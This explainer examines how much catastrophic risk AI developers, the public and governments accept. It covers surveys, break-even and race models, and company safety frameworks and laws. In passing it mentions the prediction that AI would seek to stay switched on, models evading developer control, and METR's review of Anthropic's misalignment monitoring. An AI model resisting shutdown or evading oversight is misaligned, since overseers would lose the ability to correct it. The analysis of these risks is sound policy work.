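News and events can also change everyone's views during a study, so a control group helps. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) compared students who used AI in their courses with a control group, and concern about losing personal contact changed similarly in both groups.

All these results concern everyday risks. An employee who finds that Copilot rarely makes mistakes learns very little about whether a far more capable model would escape human control. American opinion of AI has also become more negative as its use has spread. This suggests that use does not strongly reduce concern, although something else, such as fear for jobs, may have outweighed the effect.

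### What people know about AI

Evidence is mixed on whether people who know more about AI worry less, as we would expect if ignorance made the public cautious. In studies cited by Brauner and colleagues, Novozhilova and colleagues found that people with more technical skill and experience of AI trusted it more, but Lee and colleagues found that people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. Before their Harvard event, Kestin and Soares found that newcomers to the arguments about extinction gave much the same estimates as people who knew them well. The event raised many newcomers' estimates, but none of the ten attendees who called themselves experts gave a higher figure afterwards. Two gave a lower one, perhaps because they already knew the counterarguments.

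Which ideas people know about may affect their view of AI risk more than how much they know overall. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with ideas from machine learning and from AI safety. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the prediction, from AI safety, that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The experts who knew least about safety ideas also worried least about AI risk. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI that is more capable than people, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

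Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the safety research, rather than because they reject its premises. The evidence for this is thin. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The correlation may also arise because people who are already worried read more about safety. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship that Field also took part in. A few worried specialists who know the vocabulary could produce much of such a small correlation.

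Field's experiment is a better test of cause and effect. Participants read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Participants' views barely changed, and the differences between the groups were too small to rule out chance. A few minutes of reading can't replace years of study, but the result gives little reason to think that reading an article would change developers' minds.

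Few of these experts thought AGI should never be built. Field asked when people should build it, and 23% said as fast as possible, 28% soon, 42% eventually but not soon, and 7% never. Even among the safety researchers, the group most familiar with the dangers, most chose "eventually but not soon".

Ordinary voters worry more about AI risks than AI experts do. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* surveyed 118 people who had published machine-learning papers and 396 registered American voters in October 2023. Both groups rated 18 risks, from biased decisions and job losses to terrorist attacks and extinction, and voters gave higher ratings for both likelihood and impact. If the published coefficients are in log-odds, as is usual for this kind of model, a risk that experts rated 50 out of 100 would get about 58 from voters for likelihood and 66 for impact.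 Both groups thought existential risks were less likely than economic or ethical ones but would do more damage.

The larger difference was therefore over how bad the harms would be. That could reflect different beliefs about what would happen, different values, or just a habit of moving sliders further to the right. Voters also wanted slower AI development than the experts did, but their higher risk estimates could explain this even if both groups tolerated risk equally.

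These two surveys fit poorly with the idea that knowledge reduces worry. Voters, who presumably know least about AI, and safety researchers, who know most about its dangers, both appear to worry more than machine-learning researchers in general. *Intuitive toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) found large differences between toxicologists and the public, but also among toxicologists in industry, universities and government. Toxicologists were sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effects on people. Teaching the public more of the science won't settle how dangerous a chemical is when experts disagree about such a basic method. AI researchers also have no agreed method for predicting a catastrophe.

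### Sex, age, income and worldview

AI experts differ from the public in sex and age as well as knowledge. In the survey of 18 risks, the experts were 84% male with an average age of 32, while the voters were about half male with an average age of 44. Brauner's experts were 78% male with a median age of 36.5, while the public sample was 48% male with a median age of 51. Such differences matter because concern about AI varies with sex and income. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. They report that men and better-off people were the most optimistic about AI, and that women and people on lower incomes were substantially more concerned.

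This objection predates the debate about AI. *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and the later ones did not separate expertise from social and demographic factors. *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) notes that the only earlier test of accuracy relied on a mixed group of 15 experts. The 2002 study compared insurance underwriters with university students and reports that both groups were quite good at ranking causes of death by likelihood.

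Sex alone is unlikely to explain the gap in the German survey. Women made up 52% of the public sample and 21% of the experts, a difference of 31 percentage points. The public's average risk score was 15.4 points higher than the experts'. For the difference in the share of women to explain all of that, women would have to score about 50 points higher than men with the same expertise (15.4 / 0.31) on a 200-point scale. Age, income and education could account for more of the gap, but Brauner and colleagues did not adjust their comparison for any of these factors.

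Worldview may matter more than sex. In a 1994 American study, James Flynn, Slovic and C. K. Mertz found that white men rated a wide range of hazards as less risky than white women and men and women of other races did. Researchers call this the "white male effect". A biological difference between the sexes doesn't explain it well, because men of other races did not give similarly low ratings. Most of the effect came from about 30% of the white men, who saw very little risk in anything. They tended to be better educated, richer, more conservative and more trusting of authorities. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly suggest that people who do well under the present system see AI as part of it, while people who feel the system has failed them distrust both.

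Critics of expert–lay comparisons are right that a raw difference doesn't show how expertise affects judgment. To find that out, researchers would have to compare AI experts with other people of the same sex, age, income and outlook. But that comparison would measure only the effect of expertise. If the people who decide whether to release AI systems are mostly well-paid men who find many hazards less threatening than other people do, their judgments still differ from the public's, even if their knowledge of AI isn't the cause.

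## Who gains and who is exposed to the harm

Developers and the public may also set different limits because they would gain different amounts if AI goes well. Suppose a company wants to release a model. A given person gains G if all goes well and loses L in a catastrophe. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the release is worth (1 − p)G − pL to that person on average, which is above zero as long as

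p < G / (G + L)

Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm to each person, while releasing a model without a catastrophe would benefit a developer by 10 units and a citizen by 1. The developer breaks even at a catastrophe risk of 10/110, or about 9%, and the citizen at 1/101, or about 1%. If both estimate the risk at 5%, the developer wants the model released and the citizen does not, although they have the same values.

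The rule assumes people are risk-neutral, meaning they mind a 1% chance of losing 100 as much as a certain loss of 1. Someone more cautious would refuse the risk well before the break-even point. The rule also puts gains and losses on one scale, which is hard to do when the gain is money and the loss is everyone's death.

Finally, it covers a single decision, but risks accumulate over repeated releases. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) warns that if each new model from any company may carry a risk as high as Aaronson's Faust parameter of 2%, humanity is more likely to be extinct than alive after a few dozen releases.

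### Shares, prestige, jobs and liability

The figures of 10 and 1 are invented, but breaking them into parts shows what could raise or lower a person's limit. Suppose the citizen's gain of 1 comes from benefits that everyone gets, such as better medicine. The developer's 10 includes that same 1, plus 6 from stock and pay and 3 from prestige.

| Person | Gain | Loss | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
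| Citizen | 1 | 100 | 1.0% |
| Citizen who loses a job, at a cost of 0.8 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.2% |
| Citizen who loses a job, at a cost of 2 | −1 | 100 | None |
| Developer | 10 | 100 | 9.1% |
| Developer who gets no prestige | 7 | 100 | 6.5% |
| Developer who gets no shares or extra pay | 4 | 100 | 3.8% |
| Developer, if the disaster mostly hits other people | 10 | 20 | 33% |

Pay counts as a gain only if it depends on the release. An engineer who could earn the same salary elsewhere gains little from the release, while a large shareholder may gain a fortune. The citizen who loses 2 from unemployment would be worse off even if the model were perfectly safe, so no safety test could persuade that person to accept the release.

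The last row matters for disasters short of extinction. An engineered pandemic might kill mostly people in countries with weak health systems, far from the developer's offices. The imbalance can be even greater with everyday risks. If a hiring tool unfairly rejects thousands of applicants and nobody notices, its developer loses almost nothing, so it at least breaks even at nearly any probability of harm.

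A company also cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a release would earn $100 billion, and a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage. A company that had to pay for all the damage would break even at about a 1% chance of catastrophe. If it had only $1 trillion in assets, it would break even at about 9%, and victims or taxpayers would bear the other $9 trillion if the catastrophe happened. A start-up with $10 billion in assets and the same potential profit would break even at about 91%. Capped liability can therefore make a company tolerate far more risk even if nobody there is reckless. Liability gives no protection against extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

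### How a race lowers the cost of taking a risk

So far, a developer who holds back avoids the risk. In a race, a rival may go ahead instead. Let q be the probability of catastrophe in that case and g the developer's gain if the rival succeeds. The developer will go ahead if

(1 − p)G − pL > (1 − q)g − qL

Suppose the rival's model would carry a 20% risk, and the developer would gain only the shared benefit of 1 if the rival won. The developer's limit then rises from 9% to about 26.5%, because most of that danger would exist anyway. The citizen gains 1 whichever company wins, and so has no reason to accept a risk above the rival's 20%. Both may want the safer company to win, but the developer would also accept a somewhat higher risk than the rival's in order to be first.

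*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three companies, from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company would destroy what all three hope to gain, but each considers only its own loss when deciding how fast to go. Speeding up also improves a company's chance of winning the commercial prize. In the model, the racing companies take 18 months to cover this period, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If they had to follow a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the probability would be about 4%.

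Gan attributes 65% of the difference in risk to the contest for the prize and the rest to the losses that each company ignores. If the companies published all their findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and in the model they would slow to the coordinated pace even if their values stayed the same. These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 75% risk at full speed comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the contest accounts for 44% of the difference. The common rule also leaves out all losses to people outside the companies, so the public might want an even slower pace.

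People's general attitude to risk also did not predict the risks they took in a laboratory race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development in each round. An Unsafe choice paid more and moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one, but it raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were 80% to 90% higher after an opponent had done so. Players who fell behind also seemed to take more risks, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

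Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after the data failed to support their original hypotheses, so another experiment should test them. In the experiment, the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. An AI catastrophe would also hurt others, so a selfish competitor has less reason to hold back than these players had.

Governments may reason the way companies do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if they saw falling behind a rival as unacceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies already use a supposed arms race with China to justify weaker safety limits for military AI.

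### How much risk extra wealth is worth

Doubling someone's income makes more difference if they are poor than if they are rich, and the break-even rule leaves this out when it measures gains in money. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, measures gains and losses in well-being instead. If U₀ is humanity's total well-being without advanced AI and U₁ its well-being with AI that works, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is

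1 − U₀ / U₁

This is the break-even rule again, with U₁ − U₀ as the gain and U₀ as the loss.

The answer depends heavily on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption. With γ = 2, this implies that the average American already has six sevenths of the well-being that unlimited consumption could provide.

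Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live 100 years on average. The highest acceptable risks of extinction are then:

| Value of γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and 200-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger risk because an extra year of life does not lose its value as quickly as an extra dollar. Two people who agree on the odds of extinction and on future economic growth could therefore accept very different levels of risk if only one of them expects AI to cure ageing.

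Jones's analysis also implies that if money were all that mattered, rich developers should be more cautious than poor citizens. In a simpler version of the model, people decide how long to run an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year. With γ = 2, a person with average American consumption would accept a 1.7% risk of extinction for the first year. Someone who consumes half as much would accept 4%, and someone who consumes twice as much would accept only 0.8%.

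Yet in the European and American survey by Trippenbach and colleagues, people on lower incomes were more worried about AI than better-off people. They may think AI is more dangerous, and may also doubt that they will get their share of the growth, which Jones assumes everyone receives. A poor person who expects the profits to go to shareholders has little reason to accept the risk, however much an extra 10% would help. That doubt seems widespread, since the public was far less likely than AI experts to tell Pew that AI would improve how people do their jobs.

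### People alive now and future generations

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes longer life the main reason to accept risk. He argues that refusing to build superintelligence is also dangerous, since 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. He compares humanity to a patient who will die without risky surgery.

His simplest calculation considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately would raise their life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, which holds when p, the risk of extinction, is below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

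The limit also depends on age. With the same 20-year gain, an 80-year-old with eight years left breaks even at a 71% risk, and a 20-year-old with 60 years left breaks even at 25%. Bostrom expects the best launch date to be earlier for people who are old, sick or poor than for people who are healthy and comfortable. He argues that a society that prioritizes its worst-off members should therefore move faster.

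These percentages are break-even points for life expectancy, and Bostrom does not recommend a launch at 97%. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, though their life expectancy would be the same either way. In his later models, which account for this caution and for the chance to make AI safer by waiting, the best choice is often a delay of months or a few years. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers can test the actual system. But Häggström's reply to the paper, *Full speed ahead!*, points out that in some versions of the models it is best to launch immediately even at a 95% risk.

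Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and much of what living people care about. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives, but only among people already alive. He suggests it roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren an earlier one for their grandparents'. Häggström thinks most people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. The Australian survey suggests he is at least partly right. Half of the respondents refused the 1% gamble, although the 20 extra years of life it offered would alone justify a 33% risk by Bostrom's method.

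A calculation based only on life expectancy also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would be appalled by the second option, even though, unlike extinction, it leaves survivors who could have children. Jones acknowledges the same problem in his own model and says that treating extinction as worse than an equal individual risk of death could lower the limits on acceptable risk.

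Counting future people can greatly lower the highest acceptable risk. In earlier work that Häggström cites, Bostrom estimated that 10 million billion people could still live on Earth. Suppose each would live 70 years and gain nothing from superintelligence, while the 8 billion people alive now would gain 1,360 years each. The highest acceptable risk would then fall from 97% to about one in 64,000.

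However, future people might benefit from superintelligence too. When Jones gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk for unlimited consumption falls from 7% to 3% at γ = 2. If AI also doubles lifespans, the same change in weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer. The 91% figure supports a large gamble only if the choice is now or never. If people can wait for a safer system, most future generations can still have the longer lives, and people alive today would lose most from the delay.

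### Whether interest affects judgment

The break-even rule shows how unequal gains could lead to different limits, and studies of toxicologists offer some evidence on whether this happens in practice. Kraus and colleagues found that American toxicologists who worked for industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. *Intuitive toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995) found that Canadian toxicologists' technical judgments also varied with their employer.

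The Canadians' judgments also varied with gender and worldview. People who already think chemicals are safe may be more willing to work for a chemical company, so the results do not show that the job changed anyone's mind. Researchers could test whether it did by surveying the same toxicologists before and after they change employers.

These studies measured toxicologists' judgments about chemicals and their effects, not how much risk the toxicologists would accept. But people's interests can affect their risk estimates by changing how much proof they require. Suppose a test gives fairly strong but inconclusive evidence that a model could help a terrorist make a virus. A company that would lose billions from a needless delay may want more proof before it calls the model dangerous. People who live near the likely target would probably want the company to act on the evidence it already has.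 The company then reports a lower risk, even though the disagreement is about which mistake would be worse. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk.

*The Limits of Conventional Justification* cites statistical reviews of biomedical and chemical research in which industry-funded studies were significantly more likely to reach results that served their funders. Researchers can make a welcome result more likely without faking data, through their choice of study design or interpretation. AI companies that test their own models make similar choices about which tests to run and how hard to look for dangerous abilities.

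*Assessing the Reliability and Credibility of Industry Science and Scientists*, which defends the chemical industry's researchers, argues that a conflict of interest is different from bias. It says that industry scientists have expert knowledge of their employers' products and follow the ethical codes of their profession. A financial interest does not prove any particular finding wrong, but if industry-funded studies favour their funders on average, outsiders have good reason to check them.

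In the Pew and University College London surveys, AI researchers in business trusted companies more than those in academia did and more often thought the public worries too much, but the two groups were about equally likely to name existential risk as their greatest worry. Within Anthropic, senior employees tend to be more concerned, according to Marks. Senior staff usually own more shares, so if a larger financial interest simply made people see less danger, we would expect them to be less concerned. They could still accept more risk than junior staff, even if they see more of it.

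### Founders who give away their shares and would die too

Some company leaders plan to keep only a small part of their financial gains. Fortune reported in October 2026 that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If the developer in the earlier example gave away 80% of the 6 from shares and pay, its total gain would fall from 10 to 5.2 and its risk limit from 9.1% to 4.9%, still about five times the citizen's limit. A founder who wants to fund good causes also benefits from a higher share price, because they have more to give. Anthropic's founders can also donate their shares without losing their controlling vote, so the pledges do little to reduce whatever they gain from power or prestige.

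Häggström suspects that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than commercial incentives do. He infers this largely from Amodei's writing, and he admits in his 2025 paper that speculating about other people's psychology is fraught. He also suggests motives other than personal gain, such as the belief that humanity will be safer if one's own company builds superintelligence first. DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit. Distrust of DeepMind helped inspire OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI then led to Anthropic and xAI. A founder who doesn't care about money can sincerely believe that humanity is safer if their company is first, but that belief also justifies doing what makes the company rich.

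Many employees work on safety because they fear AI, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic to warn about it. Their conduct would be hard to explain if pay determined how much danger they see. It is weaker evidence about the executives who decide on releases, because they usually own more of the company and get more of the credit.

Developers and their families would also die in an extinction, which should make them more careful than a factory owner who pollutes a distant river. The break-even example already accounts for this, since the developer and the citizen both lose 100. The developer's limit would fall to the citizen's 1% only if the developer lost about ten times as much as the citizen in a catastrophe.

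Fear of one's own death may also restrain people less than it seems to. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. This is because a person who cares only about their own life could, by Bostrom's figures, lose 40 years or gain 1,360, while humanity could lose every future generation.

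## Who sets deployment thresholds now

The companies that stand to gain from releasing an AI system also decide whether it is safe enough. Twelve developers have published frameworks for making this decision, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Some governments now require such frameworks but mostly let each company choose how much risk to accept.

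### From a dangerous capability to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the steps most clearly. OpenAI first names a capability, then sets thresholds for it. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what tools available in 2021 could provide. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

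Staff then test a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. Each automated test has a score, chosen in advance, that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints. The group can ask for deeper checks, such as laboratory studies.

If the model has reached the High threshold, OpenAI may release it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company might argue that the model refuses dangerous requests even when users try to trick it, that monitors catch abusers in time, or that only trusted people have access. The advisory group recommends what to do, but the chief executive or a person they designate makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". A board committee can review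 that decision, and the board can reverse it.

In 2026, OpenAI had to apply the strictest rule in its framework, which requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The 2025 text left those safeguards to be specified later. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was revising the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra was on the market by mid-November. The threshold evidently had some effect, since OpenAI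 added monitoring, but the company was still working out what safeguards a Critical model would need when it already had one to release.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed rules of this kind. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy promised a pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes this distinction for AI that could replace the scarce experts needed to design a new biological weapon. Its standard for the industry is that developers of such AI make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself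 plans to extend protections at least as strong as its present ones to more uses and to advise policymakers on the threat, but it does not promise to meet the industry standard alone.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, the company must explain whether and why it believes the risks "are justified by corresponding benefits". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic commits to a delay in only two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead over every competitor and cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic has not matched them. In other cases,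 it says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from named capabilities, which it calls critical capability levels. Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the stronger security standard in the April 2026 update but calls the new governance section thin and notes that the company still relies on its own judgment.

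### Where the tolerance is hidden

The companies often define the severity of the harm they want to prevent, but they use a phrase instead of the probability that a risk threshold would include. OpenAI does this in two documents, the second of which is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties. For Google DeepMind, the table uses the version of its framework in force in late 2025, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes.

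| Framework | Harm it is meant to prevent | Phrase in place of a probability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | Risks remain "within acceptable levels" |
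| Anthropic | The most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems | Risks are "justified by corresponding benefits" |
| Google DeepMind, late 2025 | "Severe harm", with no definition | "Heightened risk" |

OpenAI writes in its second document that it estimates the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It may therefore have a number in mind, but it does not publish the highest probability it would accept.

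How much risk a company actually accepts depends on the pass marks it sets for its tests. Suppose 1,000 people a year ask a model for help with a biological weapon, and one in 1,000 of those who get help carries out an attack. If the safeguards stop 99% of these people, ten get help and the chance of an attack is about 1% a year. If they stop 99.9%, it is about 0.1%. One company could set its pass mark at 99% and another at 99.9%, and both could write that they had sufficiently minimised the risk, although the first accepts ten times as much. Stelling and colleagues found no company that publishes such a pass mark, for example a maximum success rate for users who try to trick the model.

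The score at which staff call a model dangerous has a similar effect. If they set it too high, the developer releases a dangerous model without special safeguards. OpenAI says it allows for this and has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had.

### Marginal risk and moving baselines

A company that judges only marginal risk has to choose what to compare its model with. For biological weapons, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, which is a stricter baseline than the previous model would be. Suppose each new model makes a novice 20% more likely to succeed in building a weapon than the model before it. Each increase looks modest, but after ten models the novice is about six times as likely to succeed (1.2^10), and only a company with a fixed baseline would have to count the whole increase.

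Companies also compare themselves with rivals. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions limit a race to the bottom but don't rule one out. If the rival later repaired or withdrew its model, OpenAI's weakened safeguards might become the easiest for an attacker to get past, but the clause does not require OpenAI to restore them.

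According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta promises in its framework to stop development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If Meta and a competitor both had such a model, neither would uniquely enable the catastrophe, and Meta could continue under a literal reading of the framework.

Anthropic defends taking rivals into account. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is most convincing for misuse, since a terrorist who can already get help from one company's model gains little from a second. It is less convincing for loss of control, because a rival's unsafe model does not make one's own any less likely to escape. If two companies each run an independent 1% risk of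 losing control of a model, the chance that at least one of them does is almost 2%, and each company adds nearly its full 1% to that total.

Anthropic has added some protection against gradual drift. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its contribution is small. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. These measures could let the public see the total risk rising, but the policy sets no level at which Anthropic would have to stop.

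### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, mostly at the non-profit SaferAI, scored all twelve published frameworks in December 2025. They rated each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One of the assessment's four parts, risk analysis and evaluation, covers how a company defines its risk tolerance and turns it into thresholds.

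| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

To score well on risk tolerance, a company had to describe the most risk it would accept in each area, express it as a probability and a severity, and explain how it chose that limit. Meta scored highest at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. Meta earned most of its credit by listing the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. xAI quantified severity, as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but only for misuse. No company combined a severity with a probability.

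The criteria also covered whether a company seeks guidance from outside experts or the public when setting its risk tolerance. Nearly every company scored zero. Google DeepMind got 10% for drawing on research and industry forums, but neither is a way to consult the public. Proposals for public consultation exist, but these companies had not included any in their frameworks.

The scores measure what companies put in writing. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good, so a company that announced a very high risk tolerance could score well, while a careful company that published little would score badly. They also chose the weights, and SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. Anthropic's score applies to the policy it replaced in February 2026. Still, a framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored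 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores.

### An outsider checks Anthropic's judgment

In October 2026, METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from pursuing unintended aims (misalignment). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

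That reason will weaken as the models improve. METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review tested Anthropic's risk estimate but not how much risk the company was willing to accept. Because "low" does not specify a probability, METR could agree that the risk was low without agreeing that it was worth taking. Reviewers also have no veto. Anthropic bars them from having a financial interest in the company and lets them publish criticism, but its executives still decide. The policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and omits information that a safety researcher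 would need, or if the Trust asks for one.

### What the law leaves to companies

Most of these frameworks stem from promises companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, and no government can enforce the promises. When Stelling and colleagues checked, six signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not published a framework.

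The European Union has gone further. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and go ahead only if it is. Probability estimates are optional. METR (2025) offers companies a template, drawn mainly from the Code, with a section for this "risk acceptance determination". The company fills in the section itself, but the EU's AI Office can question the answer, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

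California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a kind the law lists, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The law sets no limit on how probable such an incident may be. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so a company with a lax framework is less likely to be fined than one that promised more and fell short. Stelling and colleagues add that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

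New York came closer to setting a public limit. Its RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have banned releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A court could then have decided what was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's, including its 50-person definition of catastrophic risk. The law takes effect in January 2027.

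The American federal government has no published limit either, but it has intervened in releases. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. According to The Information, in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders could not tell how much risk officials would accept.

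### Companies in place of public bodies

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over a decision that belongs to democratic bodies. They rely on Starr, who compared chosen and imposed risks and helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk and leave others to decide whether society will bear it. He considered it a sign of autocracy when experts made that decision themselves. Khlaaf and Myers West write that elected representatives and regulators, advised by experts, largely set America's limits for dangerous technologies, even for nuclear power during the Cold War. Their main concern is military AI, but under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive who accepts a model's "residual risks" also does both jobs that Starr wanted to separate.

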